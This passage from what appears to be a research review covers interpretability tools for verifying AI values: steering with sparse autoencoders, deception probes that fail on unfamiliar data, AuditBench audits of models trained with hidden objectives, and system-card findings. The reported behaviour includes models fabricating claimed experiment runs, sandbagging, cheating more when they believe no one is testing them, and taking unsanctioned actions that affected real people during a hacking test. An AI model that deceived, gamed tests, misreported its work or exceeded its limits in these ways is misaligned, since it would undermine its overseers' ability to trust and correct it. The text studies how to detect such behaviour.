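The overlapping-sets model calls for switching one feature on or off, which sparse autoencoders seem to make possible. This works only if the label that researchers give a latent also describes what the latent does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a latent in Qwen3-1.7B at several strengths while asking the model about its identity. They had labelled the latent "AI self-disclaimer" because it responded to sentences in which the model denied having feelings.

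| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

When the latent was strengthened to +500, the model began to speak as a contemplative philosopher. It should have kept giving disclaimers if the label described the latent's effect. Only 12 of the 96 steered answers passed a test for varied wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, but a standard detector for broken text flagged none of the steered answers.

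Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner example. Suppressing a similar latent reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent and raised answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 6 to 100 percent. The text stayed as varied as before. A screen of 50 latents in Qwen found no other coherent switch, so this kind of mislabelling may be uncommon. However, Qwen's text became incoherent at the strengths where a switch might have appeared.

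A prototype model predicts that answers become worse examples of a disclaimer as they move past the prototype, which seems to fit the rise and fall in the table. It doesn't predict that a different and equally definite voice replaces those answers.

Edits that are harmless one at a time can also do damage together. Suppressing any one of three Qwen latents linked to philosophical talk left recipes and repair instructions intact. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed all three, 7 of 72 answers kept the outline of a recipe or other text but filled it with meaningless codes. Random changes of about the same size did this in 6 of 2,400 answers. An editor working from a list of independent set memberships would not expect this result.

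In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a latent has the same effect in different contexts. For each latent in Gemma-2-2B, they recorded how its removal changed the scores of all possible next tokens in up to 64 contexts. They call latents linked to facts, such as a city's country, "value-like", a term unrelated to ethical values. Even among these, the changes pointed in a consistent direction for only 5 of 7,715 latents in one autoencoder, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in a third.

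The test is stricter than the overlapping-sets model requires. Removing "polite" might make "please" less likely in one sentence and "kindly" less likely in another, so the scores would change differently even though both sentences became less polite. Still, the result means that an editor can't try a latent on a few prompts and assume it will have the same effect on others. It may also help explain why simpler methods steered better than sparse autoencoders in a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, which both papers cite.

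### Twenty values on a circle

Most steering studies test one behaviour at a time, so they can't show what happens to a model's other values. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 values together, using a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that arranges human values in a circle. Compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), are close together, while conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, are far apart.

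The 20 values are evenly spaced around a circle, so neighbours are 18 degrees apart. The researchers used the cosine of the angle between two values as their expected similarity, which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

The researchers built a dataset of about 26,000 items, each with a question, a value, an answer that expresses the value and a neutral answer. They used seven methods to derive a steering vector for each value from 200 of its items. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, computed the cosine similarity of every pair, and used rank correlation to compare the 190 results with the theoretical circle. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

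| Method | Source of the vector | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Differences between autoencoder latents | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | Differences between activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | Same, applied as a rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | Same, applied in many small steps | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Raw activations | No steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BiPO | Optimised on preferred answers | 0.12 | −0.01 |
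| OPT | Optimised on preferred answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | Approximates one step of such optimisation | 0.03 | −0.06 |

Methods based on differences between activations recovered part of the circle, but methods optimised on behaviour did not. Both were about as good at making the model choose answers that expressed the target value. Evidently, many vectors can produce the same choice, and only some of them reflect how the model relates that value to others.

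The circle was clearer in larger models of the same family. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, weakened it for every method. The gap between the two groups of methods remained when the researchers paraphrased all the items or used other samples. The gap also appeared with moral foundations theory, a different account that groups six moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, into two families.

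Even the best correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained. Many arguments in the source data express several values, and compatible values probably occur together more often, which alone could bring their vectors closer. In a repeat analysis using items that mostly had a single value, the correlations fell but remained significant for the activation-based methods.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested how steering a model towards one value affects others. They steered towards each of 20 values in turn and tested the model on the other 19, giving 380 pairs. In each test, the model chose between an answer that expressed the tested value and a neutral one. Some vectors have strong effects on all values and some values are easy to shift, so the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average shift, then examined the remaining effects.

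With the activation-based methods, steering towards one value tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. The methods optimised on behaviour showed almost no such pattern. Because of the subtraction, "lower" means lower than expected for that vector and that value, so an opposing value may still have risen a little.

This is hard to explain with a partition into 20 separate values, which gives no particular reason for an edit to one value to affect its neighbours. Overlapping sets can explain it if neighbouring values share features, and so can a circle on which each value is a region with its own centre. In both cases, someone who strengthens benevolence should expect universalism to rise too. Using a method that ignores the circle makes the side effects harder to predict but not necessarily smaller.

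The tests measured choices between written answers, so they come closer to measuring motive than a probe does. But they don't show that a model steered towards benevolence would act benevolently in a long task.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of fine-tuning can spread even further than those of steering. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes including the claim that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time.

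In a second version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broad change in character did not appear. The model therefore seems to have grouped the examples by what they implied about the assistant's intentions.

A partition could explain the spread from insecure code to other harmful acts only if all the affected behaviours already belonged to one class, such as "harmful". In the overlapping-sets model, training strengthened a feature that insecure code shares with other harmful acts, perhaps "deceives the user". In the prototype model, training moved the assistant towards a typical villain. Traits that are typical of villains but harm nobody, such as a taste for grand speeches, could distinguish the last two accounts. These traits should become more common if training moved the assistant towards a prototype, but not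 if it only strengthened a feature for deceiving people.

The model probably still had an accurate concept of harm after this training, because giving harmful answers to such varied questions requires one. If so, the developer would have had to repair the model by changing how it uses the concept, not by correcting its definition of "harmful".

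## What each model implies for verifying a learned value

After such a repair, the developer has to check that the model avoids deception in general, not only in the cases used to retrain it. Finding an accurate concept of deception in the activations isn't enough to show this. The other evidence needed depends on how the model groups its cases.

If deception is one cell of a partition, verification must show that the cell's boundary is in the right place. The most informative tests are pairs of similar cases on opposite sides of the boundary, such as keeping quiet about a surprise party and keeping quiet about a faulty brake. A few ordinary cases are enough to test the interior, because every case inside the cell counts equally as deception.

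If deception is a family of overlapping sets, such as false statements, misleading omissions and feigned inability, the check must cover every relevant feature. It must also rule out cases where a feature is present but its latent stays at zero, as happens in feature absorption. A latent that separates deceptive from honest cases in the test data may still approximate the concept badly on other inputs.

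If a network represents deception as graded closeness to a prototype, its aversion to deception may weaken as cases get further from that prototype. Testing it on salesmen who lie for money gives little evidence about how it would treat a progress report in which every sentence is true but a failed test goes unmentioned. Verification therefore has to show that the aversion still holds in cases like the report.

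### Two calculations

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 cases of deception, 100 of which belong to one unusual subtype.

| | Cases | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 882 (98%) | 18 |
| Unusual subtype | 100 | 20 (20%) | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 902 (90%) | 98 |

The overall rate of 90 percent doesn't show the gap, even though the subtype accounts for 80 of the 98 misses. The rate also depends on the mix of cases. If the subtype made up half of all deception in real use, the same detector would catch only 59 percent of it.

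The repair depends on the model of concepts. The developer redraws the boundary under a partition, and adds a detector for the missing feature under overlapping sets. Under prototypes, lowering the threshold would catch more of the subtype, but would also wrongly flag more honest cases that lie equally far from the centre.

A second calculation concerns tests of the model itself. If unusual cases are 1 percent of a test set, the chance that 300 random tests contain none of them is

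$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

Most random samples of 300 cases will contain a few unusual ones, but a few may not be enough. Suppose the model misbehaves in half of the unusual cases and never in ordinary ones, so that each random test has a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the problem. The probability that all 300 tests come back clean is then 22 percent. With five tests drawn only from the unusual cases, it is 3 percent. Choosing unusual cases is therefore far more efficient than adding random ones, but the tester has to know which cases are unusual for the model.

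### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Experiments with deception probes show gaps like the one in the table. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations during role-played deception, then tested it on three other datasets. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 0.5. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test.

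The activations contained the information that the original probe missed. Probes trained directly on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, even when Yoo and Skapars restricted them to the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. The original probe had evidently put its boundary in the wrong place. The directions it relied on most seemed to encode surface features of the role-play data.

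Yoo and Skapars then used labels from the new datasets to search for better directions, but still fitted the probe on role-play. With about 8 to 15 directions, the probe reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.832 on sandbagging. A developer without such labels can't run that search, so Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each direction from examples and pick the ones likely to transfer. The 19 directions it picked raised the insider-trading score to 0.881 but the sandbagging score only to 0.662. The study covers one model and one training set, and it didn't test whether altering the directions changes the model's behaviour.

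Changing the topic is a weak test of a lie-detecting probe if the form of the lie stays the same, so even perfect transfer can be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history with no ranking errors. However, all the questions shared one template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

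Larger comparisons test probes on different forms of lies. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models across seven datasets. Two probes trained on other material failed to detect lies in the dataset of questions about hazardous knowledge, and only a probe trained on the benchmark itself succeeded. A probe that is almost perfect on familiar data can even score below chance on other data, which means it tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. One cause given in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) is that a probe can confuse lying with negation and treat "The sky is not blue" much like "The sky is green".

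What a probe detects depends heavily on its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes, which differed mainly in their training data, on personas that contradict the facts. One had been trained to recognize truth using bare factual statements and could perform poorly when the same model was chatting. Some probes described as deception detectors had in effect been trained to detect lies, which would leave out deception by omission.

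Researchers often train deception probes on pairs in which the model produces the same statement under an honest instruction and a deceptive one. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variance in probe performance. Their best single probe improved on the baseline by 0.032 AUROC, while picking the best probe for each type of deception improved on it by 0.108.

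The larger gain is an upper estimate because the researchers picked the probes after seeing the results. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that it is achievable when the type is known in advance. The gain counts against a single boundary or a single centre for deception, and it fits either overlapping sets or several prototypes. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which threats they face and use a probe for each. This would solve the problem with the subtype in the table, but only after someone had noticed that subtype.

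### Are sparse autoencoders better detectors?

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether sparse autoencoders could remedy this problem. The idea was that a probe limited to a few interpretable latents would have less opportunity to pick up accidental features of its training data. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and held out new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) for testing. Ordinary linear probes performed almost perfectly and beat the probes that used autoencoder latents. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

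Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe a broader comparison in *Position* that agrees with this result. Researchers trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder latents did no better than those that used the activations directly, even with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because a latent code is computed from the activation, so it can't contain more information about the input than the activation does, and usually contains less.

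Researchers can inspect a detector built from interpretable latents and remove those that look accidental. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that removing such latents improved performance on unfamiliar data, but by much less than performance had dropped in moving to that data. Accidental features therefore explain only part of the failure. Some latents apparently match their labels on familiar data but not elsewhere.

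Goodfire, a company that develops sparse autoencoders, objects that most of these tests had well-defined tasks, clean labels and little change between training and test data, so they may underrate the method. This objection is fair for many of the 113 tasks, but less convincing for the jailbreak experiment, which deliberately changed the data.

Both tools can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose "deceptive" adds (1,0) to an activation, "polite" adds (0,1) and "in character" adds (−2,−1). Deceptive, polite replies then lie at (1,1), and honest, polite, in-character replies lie at (−2,0). A probe trained to separate these two kinds can put its boundary where the first coordinate is 0. It would then classify a deceptive, in-character reply, which lies at (−1,−1), as honest, even though its training data included both deceptive replies and in-character replies.

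*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies such failures. When its toy training data left out one combination of two features, even an autoencoder trained with the correct feature values failed to reconstruct that combination. Sparse coding, which runs a new search for the few vectors that best explain each activation, recovered all the features. Covering each feature separately is therefore not enough for a developer who relies on overlapping sets, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features.

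### Audits with a planted objective

Detectors look for something the developer has already named, whereas an alignment audit searches for unwanted behaviour that nobody has named. Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a behaviour and hiding it from the auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier exercises with human auditors. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its work was scored. In the other, auditors who could only converse with the models could not identify the ones that were hiding an ability (sandbagging), whose poor answers look much the same as those of a model that lacks it.

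AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They used four training methods for each behaviour, which gave 56 models. Half learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it, and all were further trained not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

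| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating users' messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals, and they help by adding variety. Without the second model's prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

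Some results were better than the averages, though. One group of models had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, when it used latents for regulation and criticism of government to choose what to ask about. With some outside tools, the figure was 15 of 16. In another model, which wrote ready-made answers to pass programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not reach the right hypothesis.

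A behaviour called "contextual optimism" shows why it matters to test a model in varied settings. Models with this behaviour gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else, so conversations with typical users would not have revealed it, however many were run. The agent rarely noticed the behaviour in ordinary chat, and tools that read or altered activations did not help. When the agent had the models generate users' messages in many settings, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

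Success also depended on how the researchers trained the models. Across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even this group may be easier than a real case, since narrow training leaves readable traces that a gradually acquired value might not leave. But a more capable agent might make better use of the same latents.

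### Internal features in system cards

Anthropic's system cards, which report the tests it ran on a model before or at its release, now include analyses of activations. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the company studied Claude Mythos Preview with a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and the researchers used gradients to estimate which latents affected the model's output.

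Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It uses a natural language autoencoder to turn activations into descriptions in words. An AI investigator read transcripts alongside these descriptions and looked for places where they differed. In one coding session, an early version of the model wrote that its new game strategy won decisively "in my runs". It had no way to run anything, and the descriptions at those words indicated that it was inventing the experiment.

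In other findings, the model took actions that it internally represented as wrong but described as routine. It had apparently classified its own conduct correctly, so it would have passed a test of its concept of wrongdoing. Anthropic did not consider any of the findings a sign of significant misalignment.

Anthropic applied the method to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so it helps explain known incidents but can't show how often similar thoughts accompany conduct that looks fine. The activations also came from an early snapshot, not the released model.

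The behavioural audit in the same card was much larger, with about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. Anthropic lists blind spots including very long tasks, work with other AI agents, languages other than English, and flaws that might let the model detect the simulation. It also says some behaviours are so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well". If a behaviour occurred once in 10,000 sessions, an audit of 4,100 would have a 66 percent chance of missing it. Scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour improve the odds of finding it, but only if the auditors think of the right ones.

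When Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, it announced that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute then had the model attempt a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. A prototype theorist would say that the model's respect for limits had weakened in a situation far from ordinary use, but a misplaced boundary would explain the incident equally well. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after such incidents.

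Tests can also be unrepresentative because the model may recognize that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge scored readings of the model's activations from 1 to 10. The score was 6 or more in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected a belief about being tested to a concrete choice. cheema criticizes the card for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior.

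A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat on its task. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the rates were 57 and 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and it tests a single change of wording in one environment. If the effect is general, however, cases where nobody is testing are a subtype that makes up nearly all real use and may be missing entirely from a test set.

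### Whether internal checks add coverage

A sceptic can argue that internal checks only shift the problem from verifying the model to verifying the tool, because each check relies on its tool's assumptions. A linear probe assumes that the concept has a flat boundary and that the researcher chose the right examples. A sparse autoencoder finds the kinds of concept that its design favours. A natural language autoencoder produces a description for any activation, so a fluent description is not by itself evidence that the model represents the concept described. In AuditBench, for example, honesty steering produced false confessions, creating the finding it was supposed to detect.

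The usual reply is that behavioural tests have the same weakness, because people write most of the scenarios and think of typical cases first. Passing these tests doesn't show which of the three models is correct, since all three predict good behaviour near the centre of the category. An internal check might find a problem that no scenario has revealed.

Both points are right, so the benefit of using both kinds of check depends on whether they miss the same cases. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal check each catch 20 of the 100 unusual cases in the table. If their misses are independent, together they catch 36. If they miss the same cases, because the same researcher's idea of deception shaped both the scenarios and the probe's training data, together they still catch only 20. And if the internal check runs only on transcripts that the behavioural test has flagged, the total can't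 rise above 20, however good the internal check is. A developer who wants extra coverage from internal checks should therefore also run them on a random sample of transcripts that look harmless.

Peng and colleagues propose a division of labour that would make the misses less alike. Autoencoders do poorly at detecting concepts that researchers specify in advance, but they can list concepts that nobody specified, which simple probes and prompts can't do. An auditor could use such a list to find candidate subtypes, as the agent did with AI regulation, and then write behavioural tests and train probes for each one. The auditor would still miss a subtype that has no latent of its own or whose label is misleading.
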